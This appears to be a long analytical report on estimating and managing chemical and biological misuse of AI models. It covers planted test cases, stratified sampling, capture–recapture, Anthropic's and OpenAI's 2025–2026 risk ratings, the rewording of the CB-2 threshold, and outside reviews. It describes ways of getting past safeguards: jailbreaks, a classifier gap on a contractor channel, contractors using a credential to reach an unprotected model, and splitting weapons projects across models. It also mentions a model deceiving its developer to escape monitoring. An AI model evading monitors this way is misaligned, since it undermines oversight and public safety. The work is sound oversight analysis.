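A developer can estimate the detection probability, d, by planting test cases. It runs simulated misuse attempts through its normal systems and counts how many its monitors and staff detect. The staff should not know which cases are planted, or they might look more carefully than usual.

Suppose the developer plants 50 simulated projects and its staff recognise 30. The estimate of d is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 45% to 74%. If they also found 12 real attempts that year, the estimated total is 12 / 0.6, or 20 attempts. The uncertainty in d alone gives a range from 16 to 27.

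Planted test cases have to resemble the misuse the developer is trying to count. A single dangerous question tests a classifier but not whether monitors can recognise a long project, so some test cases should split a project into harmless-looking pieces and spread them across conversations or accounts. The developer can keep the content safe by using a harmless stand-in for the weapon, but its monitors would then have to treat the stand-in as dangerous.

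Testers also tend to use tricks they already know. Pramod and colleagues warn that benchmark results probably overstate real safety because actual adversaries can be more inventive. If staff recognised real projects as often as planted ones, at 60%, the 12 attempts they found would imply a total of 20. If they recognise only 20% of real projects, the total is 60. Asking outsiders to design some of the cases would reduce this error but could not eliminate it.

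Planted cases also test only the channels they pass through. Anthropic regularly sends the same prompts through Amazon's and Google's cloud services and its own platform to check that the classifiers block the same content on each. Such a check would have revealed the eleven-month gap in contractor traffic only if someone had also sent the prompts through the human feedback platforms. According to The Next Web, Anthropic later admitted that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

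### Sampling rare events

Random sampling avoids most selection bias because every conversation has the same chance of being read. But misuse is so rare that the sample has to be very large. Suppose a developer reads 3,000 of its 100 million conversations and finds no misuse. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the misuse rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which still allows for up to 100,000 conversations involving misuse. To lower that limit to 100 conversations, the developer would have to read three million and find no misuse in them.

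Stratified sampling uses the same effort more efficiently. The developer divides its conversations into groups by a classifier's risk score, reads some from each group and scales up the results separately. It could, for example, read 1,000 conversations from each of three groups:

| Risk score | Conversations | Dangerous among 1,000 read | Estimated total | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 50 | 500 | About 380 to 650 |
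| Middle | 1 million | 1 | 1,000 | 25 to 5,600 |
| Low | 99 million | 0 | 0 | Up to about 300,000 |

The estimated total is 1,500. If the developer ignored the groups and applied the overall rate of 51 in 3,000 to all its traffic, it would estimate 1.7 million. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real conversations, shows how large this mistake can be. It includes a representative sample in which 40 of 1,169 usable messages, about 3%, needed the model's memory of earlier conversations. It also includes 364 messages selected because they needed memory. Pooling the two would raise the apparent rate to 26%, so *RealCompanion* calculates rates from the representative sample alone.

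Stratification gives a good estimate of misuse in the high-risk group but leaves the low-risk group almost unmeasured. Careful actors would be in the low-risk group, because they write requests that get low scores. The upper limit on misuse in that group is three times as high as in the plain random sample, because the developer read only a third as many conversations. A stratified sample is therefore better for estimating the misuse that a classifier can recognise, but a plain random sample is slightly better for setting an upper limit on the misuse it misses.

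Pinterest uses a continuous version of the same idea. It gives content with a higher risk score a greater chance of selection, then weights each violation by the inverse of that chance, so a violation with a 1 in 10 chance counts as ten. The score affects only which items Pinterest examines, so the estimates remain comparable when Pinterest changes its threshold for removing content. But if a developer applied this method to misuse, one dangerous conversation with a 1 in 100,000 chance of selection would add 100,000 to the estimated total. The developer should check any such case carefully before publishing that total.

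### Estimating unseen actors from two channels

Capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, estimates how many cases two searches have both missed. Suppose a developer's classifiers find 20 hostile actors and a separate channel, such as outside tips, finds 15. Five actors are on both lists. The classifiers therefore found five of the 15 actors known from tips, or one third. If they also found one third of all hostile actors, their 20 finds imply a total of 60:

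20 × 15 / 5 = 60

The two channels found 30 different actors between them, out of an estimated total of 60, so about 30 remain unseen. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a small overlap. If the channels had three actors in common instead of five, the estimated total would be 100, and with eight it would be about 38.

The method assumes that being on one list does not make an actor more likely to be on the other. This assumption can fail because people who write openly about weapons to a chatbot may also tell acquaintances, who then report them. Suppose there are 240 hostile actors, 40 of them careless and 200 careful. The classifiers find 40% of the careless actors and 2% of the careful ones, while tips reveal 30% and 1.5%. The developer would then find 20 actors through classifiers and 15 through tips, with about five found by both. It would again estimate a total of about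 60, a quarter of the true number, because the large overlap among careless actors makes both channels look much more thorough than they are.

Other errors make the estimate too high. The lists will overlap too little if a ban after a classifier flag stops an actor before anyone can send a tip, or if a person uses different names and investigators fail to match them. False alarms can raise the estimate even more. If six people on each list are innocent and none of them is on both, removing them leaves lists of 14 and 9 with five people in common, and the estimate falls from 60 to 25.

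Channels that fail for different reasons give the best results. Two language models reading the same transcripts work poorly because a good cover story may get past both. Transcript review and payment records would be better, since someone who disguises their science may not disguise how they pay. A third channel would let the developer check whether some pairs overlap more than expected and adjust for it. But no combination of channels can count people whom all of them miss, such as those who use only downloaded models. If investigators have matched identities carefully and removed false alarms, the developer should usually treat the result as a minimum.

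## How developers have revised their estimates

Since May 2025, tests, usage, incidents and policy changes have each led Anthropic or OpenAI to revise some part of how they assess or manage chemical and biological risk. Tests have mostly changed what the companies believe their models can do. Misuse seen in traffic has led to stronger safeguards but apparently hasn't changed any published rating. The clearest correction so far followed an incident in which reviewers found no clear misuse.

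### The record from May 2025 to September 2026

Anthropic decided to strengthen the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before it had finished testing the model. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well below the danger threshold but had improved on tasks that stand in for weapons work, so the company chose to give its next top model stronger safeguards whether or not tests showed a need. It wanted them ready in time and expected to have to improve them with experience. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some of those tasks, and some outside testers said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested.

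Anthropic gave figures in February 2026 that help explain why it could not rule out the danger. In the trial where people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic had set its threshold at 2.8 times that score, or 70%. People using Opus 4 scored 63%, with a margin of 13 points either way, so the true figure could have been above the threshold. People using the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, with a margin of 11 points. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger ASL-3 protections and left Sonnet 4 under its ordinary ones.

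In 2025 Anthropic said it might withdraw Opus 4's ASL-3 protections if further study showed that the model did not need them. Nine months later it was still significantly uncertain about the model's risk. It was also reserving its expensive uplift trials for weaker models, because every model at least as capable as Opus 4 got ASL-3 protections automatically. This is a sensible way to spend a testing budget if the only goal is to decide which safeguards to apply, but it leaves the chance of success, p, poorly known for the strongest models.

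OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it classified ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites and run code, as having High capability in biology. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, a commentary for the security organisation NTI, Teran praises the company for acting without definitive evidence of risk. OpenAI trained the system to refuse dangerous requests, monitored biology conversations automatically, and had people watch for violations that might justify suspending an account or calling the police. It expected that making a weapon would take weeks or months of repeated questions, so it looked for patterns over long periods as well as single requests.

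By February 2026, Anthropic could also consider how its safeguards had performed in use. It rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible", partly because it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak against its classifiers since May 2025. It had earlier predicted that highly effective ones would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It also admitted that fixing the jailbreaks found by bug bounty participants and other outside testers had taken longer than it hoped. Its "low" rating for novel weapons relied on its models' limited capabilities.

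Anthropic's risk rating for known weapons stayed at "very low but not negligible" when Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April, according to hugobowne's summary of the model's documentation. The summary also lists more robust classifiers among the protections. Mowshowitz describes the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as big, so the unchanged rating implies that Anthropic thought its safeguards had improved enough to offset it.

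The next major models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, shared a system card (the document a developer publishes with a new model). According to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 met the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, and applied protections for both. It reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.1 in September. *Review of the CB risk determination*, written by outside reviewers, agrees with that conclusion but says the reviewers knew of no new automated CB-2 test since 28 May.

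| Date | What changed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Opus 4 released with ASL-3 protections | Inconclusive tests, after an earlier decision to prepare |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent classified as High in biology | Precaution about capability |
| February 2026 | First ratings: very low for known weapons, low for novel ones | Tests and experience with safeguards |
| May 2026 | CB-2 threshold reworded | Policy |
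| June 2026 | Fable 5 released with almost all biology blocked | Tests and precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | Fable 5's biology classifier narrowed | Cost to legitimate users |
| 14 August 2026 | Known weapons rated low, and February's rating corrected | Incident |
| September 2026 | Misuse cases published, with safeguards strengthened in response | Usage |

The September entry is the only one driven by observed misuse. Anthropic says in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) that it used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards, but it does not announce a new risk rating. That is reasonable for the biological cases, which establish neither hostile intent nor much uplift. But they are evidence about whether a hostile expert team would use a model like Claude, and the next Risk Report should take that into account.

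### The August 2026 correction

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "low" and revised its February rating from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the risks of the most serious harms were still low but not as low as in the previous report. For known weapons, this matches the ratings as first published, but after the revision both reports have the same rating, and only Anthropic's view of the earlier period has changed.

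Anthropic raised its risk rating after learning that blocking classifiers had not run on contractor traffic for eleven months. It found no clearly concerning misuse in that traffic and thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk. The rating still rose because it describes how exposed the world was to harm, and that exposure had been greater than previously believed.

February's rating also relied on Anthropic's expectation that periods when its classifiers were down and the model answered harmful questions would be rare. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would treat any such period as somewhat worse than one when a universal jailbreak was available. The expectation turned out to be wrong, because by then the classifiers had been off on the contractor platforms for about nine months.

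The effect of this gap alone on s, the share of assistance that safeguards let through, depends on how many hostile users could reach it. Suppose hostile users get 10% of the model's assistance where safeguards run and all of it where they do not. The overall share then rises from 10% to 10.9% if 1% of hostile users have access to the unprotected channel, and to 19% if 10% do. Few people seeking a weapon are likely to have been working as contractors, so the direct effect was probably small.

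The gap has a larger effect as evidence about other channels. Suppose a developer has 11 channels and thinks there is an 80% chance that its checks are sound and a 20% chance that they are weak. Each channel has a 2% chance of an unnoticed gap if the checks are sound and a 20% chance if they are weak. The developer inspects one channel and finds a gap. This is ten times as likely if the checks are weak, so the odds of weak checks rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of 71%.

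| | Before the discovery | After finding and closing one gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that checks are weak | 20% | 71% |
| Chance of a gap in any other given channel | 5.6% | 15% |
| Chance of at least one gap in the other ten | 32% | 69% |
| Expected number of open gaps | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The developer has closed a gap but should still expect to have more open gaps than it previously thought. Anthropic used this reasoning to conclude that other, similar issues had become more likely, and it doesn't require any evidence of misuse.

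The cause could recur elsewhere, so the update should be larger than if it could not. Any other channel wrongly given the same internal-use setting would have lost both its blocking and its logging, leaving no record of the failure. The contractors who obtained a credential and used Mythos Preview without biological classifiers exposed another failure, but it was on the same platforms, so it is weaker evidence about the rest of the company's systems than a failure on a different platform would have been.

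Updating this way could discourage developers from looking for gaps, because a developer that never inspects its channels never has to raise its rating. The remedy is to start with a realistic estimate instead of assuming that uninspected channels are safe. In the example, a developer that has checked nothing should already expect 0.6 open gaps, and a clean inspection would lower that figure. Developers would have a reason to look if outsiders treated uninspected systems as riskier than inspected ones.

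Correcting February's rating also keeps the ratings comparable over time. If Anthropic had changed only the August rating, risk would have appeared to jump in the period when Anthropic closed the gap, even though the risk had been there since May 2025.

### Rewording the CB-2 threshold

The CB-2 threshold changed for a different reason. Until May 2026 it covered models able to "significantly help" threat actors create or obtain novel weapons and deploy them. Anthropic (2026) dates the revision to version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk, which took effect on 26 May. August's Risk Report was the first to use the new threshold. The details below come from version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective in July:

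| Element | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Functionally substitutes for scarce human expertise |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Whose expertise it replaces | Not specified | One of a small number of world-leading specialists, for example hundreds |
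| Compared with what | Not specified | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The revision makes the threshold harder to reach by requiring substitution rather than significant help, but easier by reducing the harm required. The 2023 baseline also makes the threshold easier to reach than a comparison with current tools would. If every developer's models improve together, each new model may add little to what the others offer, even as all of them improve further on the 2023 baseline.

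Anthropic's stated reason is that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". Its February report supports this, comparing the role of AI in a novel weapons project to that of a team of world-class experts helping to generate and test ideas. The old wording was also hard to apply. Experts who tested Opus 4.6 found that it made research faster and broader but did not consistently produce new insights. People could reasonably disagree about whether that is significant help, but it clearly falls short of replacing a leading specialist.

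The objection is that Anthropic moved the threshold as its models approached it. In February the company judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced actors uplift towards novel weapons. By August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic said that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. That admission would have made it much harder to say that the models fell short of the old threshold.

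The risk rating for novel weapons also stayed at low, with substantial uncertainty, between February and August, according to Webull's summary of the August report. But one of the main reasons for the February rating, the models' limited capabilities, is now weaker. If the models may now provide significant uplift, a low rating has to rely more on safeguards or on how rarely anyone tries and succeeds.

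Mowshowitz calls substitution a reasonable primary scenario but worries about considering only that path. His concern is justified. For example, a team with a 1% chance of making a novel weapon would have about a 5% chance if a model did enough routine analysis for the team to test five times as many designs. The model would have multiplied the risk by five, but it would not cross the threshold as worded because it had not replaced a leading specialist.

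Mowshowitz also objects more broadly to how companies revise their commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original policy as built on if-then commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability. Mowshowitz accepts that a developer must sometimes relax its rules, since otherwise it could never risk adopting strict ones. But he expects companies to reinterpret any threshold that a model crosses harmlessly, and he wants a much higher bar for changing rules in response to a pending event.

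A developer can test whether a new threshold definition is better or merely convenient by applying the old and new definitions to the same cases. These should include past and hypothetical models, some that cross only the old threshold and some that cross only the new one. Specialists would then rank the cases by danger without knowing how each definition classifies them. The new definition is better if it matches their ranking more closely than the old one does, and merely convenient if it mainly reclassifies models the developer is about to release.

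The timing counts against Anthropic, which changed the wording about two weeks before it published the system card for Mythos 5. But it applied the protections for both thresholds to that model, so the change does not seem to have been a way to avoid new safeguards. Crossing CB-2 would still have been awkward, because Anthropic recommends that the whole industry be able to resist well-resourced attackers trying to steal models above that threshold. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's own security does not aim to stop nation states.

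On balance, the new threshold is the better definition, but Anthropic should not have dropped the old one. gentic.news argues that findings are biased towards "not crossed" because dangerous capabilities are hard to measure, and it proposes intermediate warning levels. The old threshold's "significantly help" wording could have served as one. Readers would then have learned that models had probably passed the warning level but could not yet replace a specialist.

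### From an estimate to a decision

A risk estimate is useful only if it can change what a developer does. The basic rule is to tighten safeguards when the harm this would be expected to prevent is greater than the cost to legitimate users:

q × r × H > C

q is the yearly chance that the model's help leads to a catastrophe, and r is the share of that chance the tighter safeguard would remove. H is the harm if the catastrophe happens, and C is the yearly burden on legitimate users.

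For H, a developer could use the $13.8 trillion in lost economic output from COVID-19 that Anthropic cites in its February report. This figure excludes the 7–13 million excess deaths. If q is 1 in 100,000 and a stricter classifier would halve it, then r is 0.5 and the expected benefit is 0.00001 × 0.5 × $13.8 trillion, or $69 million a year.

Suppose the classifier takes up ten hours a year for each of 20,000 researchers, whose time is worth $100 an hour. That costs $20 million, so the developer should tighten the classifier. But if 20 of those researchers also abandon projects worth $5 million each, the total cost is $120 million, and the developer should not tighten it, because doing so is then worthwhile only if q is above about 1 in 57,500.

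The benefit of tightening the classifier includes only the harm that tightening would prevent. If half of the hostile users the classifier stops could get equally good help from another model, r falls to 0.25 and the benefit falls to about $35 million. Tightening would still be worthwhile at a cost of $20 million, but by a much smaller margin.

The rule also explains why a developer should sometimes act on weak evidence. Suppose a safeguard costs legitimate users $100 million a year, and that leaving it out would cause $2 billion a year in expected harm if the model is dangerous and none if it is not. The safeguard is worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%. If the developer starts at 2% and sees a result with a likelihood ratio of 3, the probability rises to 5.8%, and it should add the safeguard even though the model is probably safe. Anthropic's decision about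 Opus 4 makes sense by this reasoning.

Relaxing a safeguard requires stronger evidence because the developer must become confident that the model is safe. If the probability of danger is now 20%, and a trial with a 50% chance of detecting real uplift and a 5% false alarm rate finds none, the probability falls to 11.6%, so the safeguard should stay. If the trial had a 90% chance of detecting uplift and the same false alarm rate, the probability would fall to 2.6%, which is low enough to relax the safeguard.

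A developer could also reasonably set the threshold for relaxing safeguards below 5%. If it tightens them by mistake, it hears complaints within days and can reverse the decision, but it may not notice a mistaken relaxation until an attack. It might therefore tighten safeguards above 5% and relax them only below 2%, in which case even the better trial would not be enough on its own to justify relaxing them. The gap also prevents small changes in the estimate from switching safeguards on and off.

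This caution has limits, because lost research can also cause irreversible harm, such as when patients die before a delayed treatment arrives. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February for not extending its safeguards to every use that might help someone make a novel weapon. It was unsure whether reducing that risk to a very low level, by any method, would do enough good to justify the damage to beneficial life sciences.

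A developer should build caution into its decision rule, not its estimate. If it believes the chance of danger is 5% but reports 10%, and also sets a low threshold for acting, it has counted the same caution twice. The inflated estimate will mislead anyone who uses it for another purpose.

### Relaxations of biology safeguards in 2026

Anthropic made the main relaxation of safeguards in 2026 on 7 August, when it narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier. A lower estimate of danger did not prompt the change. In the same announcement, Anthropic said the model could give a malicious actor capabilities they could not find anywhere else. Anthropic had blocked almost all biology queries at launch because its classifiers could not yet separate harmless requests from dangerous ones precisely enough. The alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months, including for people who had no interest in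 biology.

Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. The new version allows many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and clinical care. It still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, along with some borderline requests that are very likely harmless.

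In terms of the decision rule, the update was meant to reduce C while leaving r almost unchanged. This kind of relaxation is the easiest to justify because it does not depend on the model being safer than before. It does depend on the new classifier catching as much dangerous content as the old one, and Anthropic has published no detection rate for either. If, for example, the old classifier caught 99% of dangerous requests and the new one catches 97%, the share getting through would triple. Users would not see that change, because they would notice only that the model had become more helpful.

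When Fable 5's classifier diverts a request, Opus 5 can still answer it. Opus 5 has less biological capability than Fable 5, but it drafted the orthopoxvirus grant application. Diversion therefore reduces risk only through Opus 5's lower capability and its own safeguards. As Opus 5's successors improve, the fallback will need to be reassessed even if Fable 5's classifier stays the same.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program also gives verified life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. The justification is that verified users are less likely to be hostile. If 1 in 100,000 users in general were hostile but only 1 in a million verified users were, the expected harm from each verified user would be a tenth of that from an average user of the same model. Blocking would also hinder verified users more, because they do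 more biology.

Verification creates a risk, since a hostile person might pass the vetting or steal a verified user's credentials. In February, Anthropic considered this kind of abuse of an exemption unlikely but not implausible, and expected to grant more exemptions over time. If the number of verified accounts grew tenfold, the chance that one was hostile or stolen would also grow roughly tenfold, unless the vetting improved. Expanding the programme therefore requires evidence about accounts and credentials, which a good result on a biology test would not provide.

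Anthropic had also relaxed its safeguards earlier, by giving offline monitoring a lower priority. That decision is harder to justify, because less monitoring leaves a developer with less evidence for deciding later whether to relax other safeguards.

### A procedure for revising the estimate

These revisions would be easier to trust if the company had written down beforehand what would cause them. In February, Anthropic listed what it monitors, including changes in the time a user needs to gain uplift, differences between cloud platforms, leaked credentials, and signs that jailbreaks sell for more than its own rewards. It mostly did not say how large a change would move the rating. Without such thresholds, a company can decide afterward that a signal was too weak to change the rating.

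A written trigger names the signal, the factor it affects and the result that would move the estimate in each direction. The numbers here are only illustrations:

| Signal | Factor | Raises the estimate | Lowers the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts sent through every channel | s | Any channel runs without classifiers for more than a day | Every channel passes for six months |
| Planted misuse projects | d, then λ | Staff recognise fewer than half, so more attempts may be going unseen | Staff recognise at least 80% and real sightings do not rise |
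| Laboratory trial with novices and a current model | p | The share who finish doubles | No effect, in a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling |
| Attempts per million users, corrected for detection | λ | The rate doubles | The rate halves, with the same number of users |

Each row should also include an action. For example, if a channel runs without classifiers for more than a day, the developer might suspend access through it, search its traffic and test every other channel within two weeks. Agreeing on the actions in advance matters most for disruptive ones, because people will have strong reasons to argue against them when they are due.

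Reviews also need fixed dates, so that a developer cannot wait for favourable results. Anthropic expects to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Under an earlier version of its policy, it finished one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It later extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The delay was trivial and the reason for the extension is fair, but a longer interval leaves an outdated rating in place for longer. If Anthropic understood the contractor gap when closing it in April, the February rating of "very low" stood for about four months after the company had reason to doubt it.

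A useful rule would be to publish an immediate update whenever new information would have changed the last rating. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy refines its approach to updates between reports for individual models. The rule of updating immediately should also cover safeguards, because the contractor gap affected a channel used by several models.

The third part of the procedure is a log of predictions, with dates and probabilities. Anthropic's record shows why this is useful. In February, its forecast that effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in five looked good, because Anthropic knew of none. Its expectation that classifier outages would be rare was already wrong, but the size of the error can't be measured because Anthropic hadn't said how rare it expected them to be.

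The Brier score, a simple way to grade such forecasts, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of finding another unprotected channel within six months and a second gives 40%. If someone finds one, the forecasters score 0.81 and 0.36. If nobody does, they score 0.01 and 0.16. One result proves little, but an average over 50 predictions would begin to show whose estimates deserve more weight.

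Risk ratings need numerical definitions. Mowshowitz points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" do not seem to have strict definitions, so the choice of rating depends partly on impression. If "low" meant a yearly chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, readers could tell whether a changed rating reflected a tenfold increase in risk or a small step across a boundary.

Finally, the developer should state what observation would lower its estimate. Under the rules of probability, the average of the possible estimates after a test, weighted by their likelihood, must equal the estimate before it. If the estimate is 10% and a test has a 1 in 4 chance of raising it to 30%, the test must lower it to about 3% the rest of the time. A test that could not lower the estimate should not raise it either, so it is not worth running.

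The natural way to justify reversing the August correction would be to inspect every other channel. In the earlier example, the developer expected 1.5 open gaps in its ten remaining channels. If it inspected all ten with a method that finds 80% of gaps and found none, the chance that its checks are weak would fall from 71% to 34%. The expected number of open gaps would fall to about 0.2, lower than before it discovered the first gap. A similar result would give Anthropic good grounds for returning the rating for known weapons to "very low", provided its models and users had not changed in the meantime.

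## How evidence is shared and checked outside the developer

Even a developer that inspects all its channels sees only the requests that pass through them. The virology platform in the chikungunya case sent acceptable requests to Claude and the rest to another company's model, so neither company's logs covered the whole project. In a dating-app fraud described in the same Anthropic threat report, Claude wrote the fake users' messages, while other companies' models suggested replies and made profile pictures.

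When a user splits a project across models from different developers, each developer may have only weak evidence of misuse even if the combined evidence is strong. Suppose 1 in 10,000 life scientists using AI is hostile. A hostile scientist splits a project across three developers' models, and each developer sees requests that are 20 times as likely to come from a hostile user as from an innocent one. Each developer alone would estimate about a 0.2% chance that the user is hostile. If the three sets of requests are independent evidence, the combined likelihood ratio is 8,000, which raises that chance to 44%. They would rarely be fully independent, since all three developers may be reacting to the same fact, such as the user hiding their location, but even a combined ratio of 1,000 would give about 9%.

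Adding up developers' counts of hostile groups does not give a reliable total, because more than one developer may count the same group. If three developers each report 10 groups, there may be anywhere from 10 to 30 different groups, and only matching the groups' identities across developers can narrow that range.

Companies also seldom know the intent behind a request. A government may have evidence of it, such as what an institute has bought, who directs it and what its former staff say about it. But Anthropic argues that AI providers see real-world use that governments and international bodies do not. It gives the toxin redesign case as an example, because the researcher told Claude things that the official progress reports obscured.

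A government could tell a developer which institutions to worry about without explaining how it knows. The developer would then have to act on a claim it could not check, and if the claim was wrong, it might ban innocent scientists. But a reliable tip that an institute belongs to an active weapons programme could change the estimate of intent more than months of reading transcripts would.

### What developers can share

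Another company can use account indicators, such as network addresses, payment details and email patterns, to search its own logs for the same user. Anthropic has already used such indicators to link its own cases, tracing logins on the orthopoxvirus reseller's account to servers used by a banned group of fake accounts. But that reseller had more than a dozen customers, and Anthropic described a concerning project by only one of them. A match is therefore a good reason to investigate an account but a poor basis for banning it, since a company that banned everyone who matched would mostly ban people with no known connection to the research.

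Anthropic shares far more indicators for some harms than for others. For the dating-app fraud, it published web domains, a server address and the names of app packages, and gave Apple and Google further details privately. For the biological cases, it withheld the institutions, the countries and many technical details. It explained that naming working scientists could put them in danger. That is a good reason, but as a result, a company that Anthropic did not contact directly could search for the fraud but not for the virology platform.

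Case summaries are easier to publish. A useful summary gives the broad type of agent, the stage of the work, the help the model gave and what the safeguards did, and it can leave out the experimental steps. Anthropic's five cases mostly follow this pattern, but four of them lack an expert judgement of uplift, which Anthropic could add without revealing anything hazardous.

Developers' counts of misuse attempts can be compared only if they come with denominators, such as the number of users, and error rates. Suppose one developer confirms 40 attempts among 100 million users and catches 80% of attempts, while another confirms ten among the same number of users and catches 10%. Dividing each count by its catch rate gives estimated totals of 50 and 100, so the second developer has the higher estimate despite confirming a quarter as many attempts.

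Developers have some reason to keep a classifier's error rates by topic private, because those rates would show attackers where it is weakest. An overall average is safer to publish but hides that weakness. The sensible compromise is to publish the average and show the rates by topic to an auditor.

### What has passed through the existing channels

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, has worked on biological misuse since before these cases became public. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists secure networks for sharing threat intelligence as a possible safeguard. It says companies would have to build trust with governments and each other, and deal with legal limits, privacy and commercial secrecy. The brief also suggests that developers share what they know about AI-enabled misuse with companies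 that make DNA to order. Those companies screen orders for dangerous sequences, so they may see a project when it moves from a conversation to physical material.

According to the brief, refusing a malicious request outright may lead the user to change methods, making misuse harder to detect. This strengthens the case for sharing evidence of such requests, since the next company the user tries will not otherwise know about the refusal.

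A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) said that no single organisation could manage the risks from AI agents that operate specialised biology software, and again called for better information sharing. It noted that warning signs may be spread over tool calls, code and data access instead of appearing in one conversation. Neither brief describes a case that one member shared with another. Members may well share cases privately, but outsiders cannot use those cases to revise a risk estimate.

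The best-documented exchange was directly between companies and governments. In May 2026, Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with the affected AI companies and with government authorities, and worked with partners to take down the networks that had disguised the traffic. The public account does not include what the recipients found. The company whose model received the rerouted prompts could check whether that model answered them, which would show how much help Claude's refusals had denied the users. OpenAI, by contrast, did not refer the hundreds of poison and bioweapon queries to the authorities, so no one outside the company checked its judgement that they were not credible threats.

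Three sets of rules require or will require some developers to report incidents. The European Union's AI Act has imposed this duty since August 2025, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how signatories can meet it. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its final version largely follows California's definitions.

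| Rule | What triggers a report | Usual deadline | Does a foiled attempt count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm, or a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not by itself |
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain failures of control over a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Not by itself |
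| New York's RAISE Act | Largely as in California | 72 hours | Not by itself |

All three mainly cover harm that has already happened, so a developer could stop 50 attempts in a year and owe no incident report on any of them. Anthropic's contractor gap probably would not have counted either, because reviewers found no harm. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have come closer to covering such cases, because it counted critical failures of technical controls that showed an increased risk of critical harm.

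Anthropic has proposed a federal-style framework with a similar list of incidents, including harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. A misuse attempt that was stopped fits none of these. The proposal also prioritizes biological weapons without naming chemical ones, so it would do little about the shortage of evidence about chemical risks.

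A duty to report misuse attempts would need to define "attempt" carefully, or the developer with the broadest definition would report the most attempts and look the most dangerous. One workable rule would require developers to report a case once staff have read it and at least two reviewers consider it a probable weapons project. Governments would then get a small number of serious cases instead of thousands of false alarms.

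### The MCNAIR review of Claude Mythos 5.1

Outsiders can also check a developer's conclusions. The most detailed public check of a recent chemical and biological finding is the review of Claude Mythos 5.1 published by MCNAIR, which agreed with Anthropic about CB-2. Its main criticism was that the finding relied on so few experts, with only three for chemical weapons.

Agreement among three experts establishes very little. If all three chemical experts had found no serious help, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar experts who would have found some would be 63%. For ten experts the limit is 26%, and for 30 it is about 10%. However, a specialist who identifies the exact point where a model's plan would fail gives better evidence than several who only report that they were unimpressed.

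The reviewers also expect slow, human-run tests to become impractical as models improve, especially when a company is already using a powerful model internally. They want more experts and new automated tests aimed at the steps that most limit a weapons project. They suspect the model's computing budget was too small on the sequence design task, and they ask Anthropic to show how the score changes with more computing. Their own figures suggest the shortfall could be larger than their estimate of two to ten times. Two to three hours of a specialist's time at the wages they quote would cost $300 to $750, or six to 15 times the model's $50 token budget, although the model also had a graphics processor.

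The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence. At a minimum, they want an assessor to see all the private data behind the finding and get answers to follow-up questions. Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply.

That criticism also applies to the review. The reviewers worked from what Anthropic had published, so they would probably have reached the same conclusion if the company had left out an alarming result. Their agreement is evidence that Anthropic reasoned sensibly from the published results, but only weak evidence that those results are complete.

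Anthropic gave METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, non-public material for its review of the part of the company's February Risk Report about models automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk anyway. METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the rating because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* takes into account corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, and raises no remaining objections to how the company presented the evidence. METR was still not satisfied with the reasoning. A similar review of the chemical and biological sections could catch errors that readers of the public version cannot find.

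### Who can demand a review

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can demand an outside review of a Risk Report or any section of it. According to Anthropic's change log, the Trust gained this power and the right to approve the reviewers on 29 April 2026. The review can be public or private.

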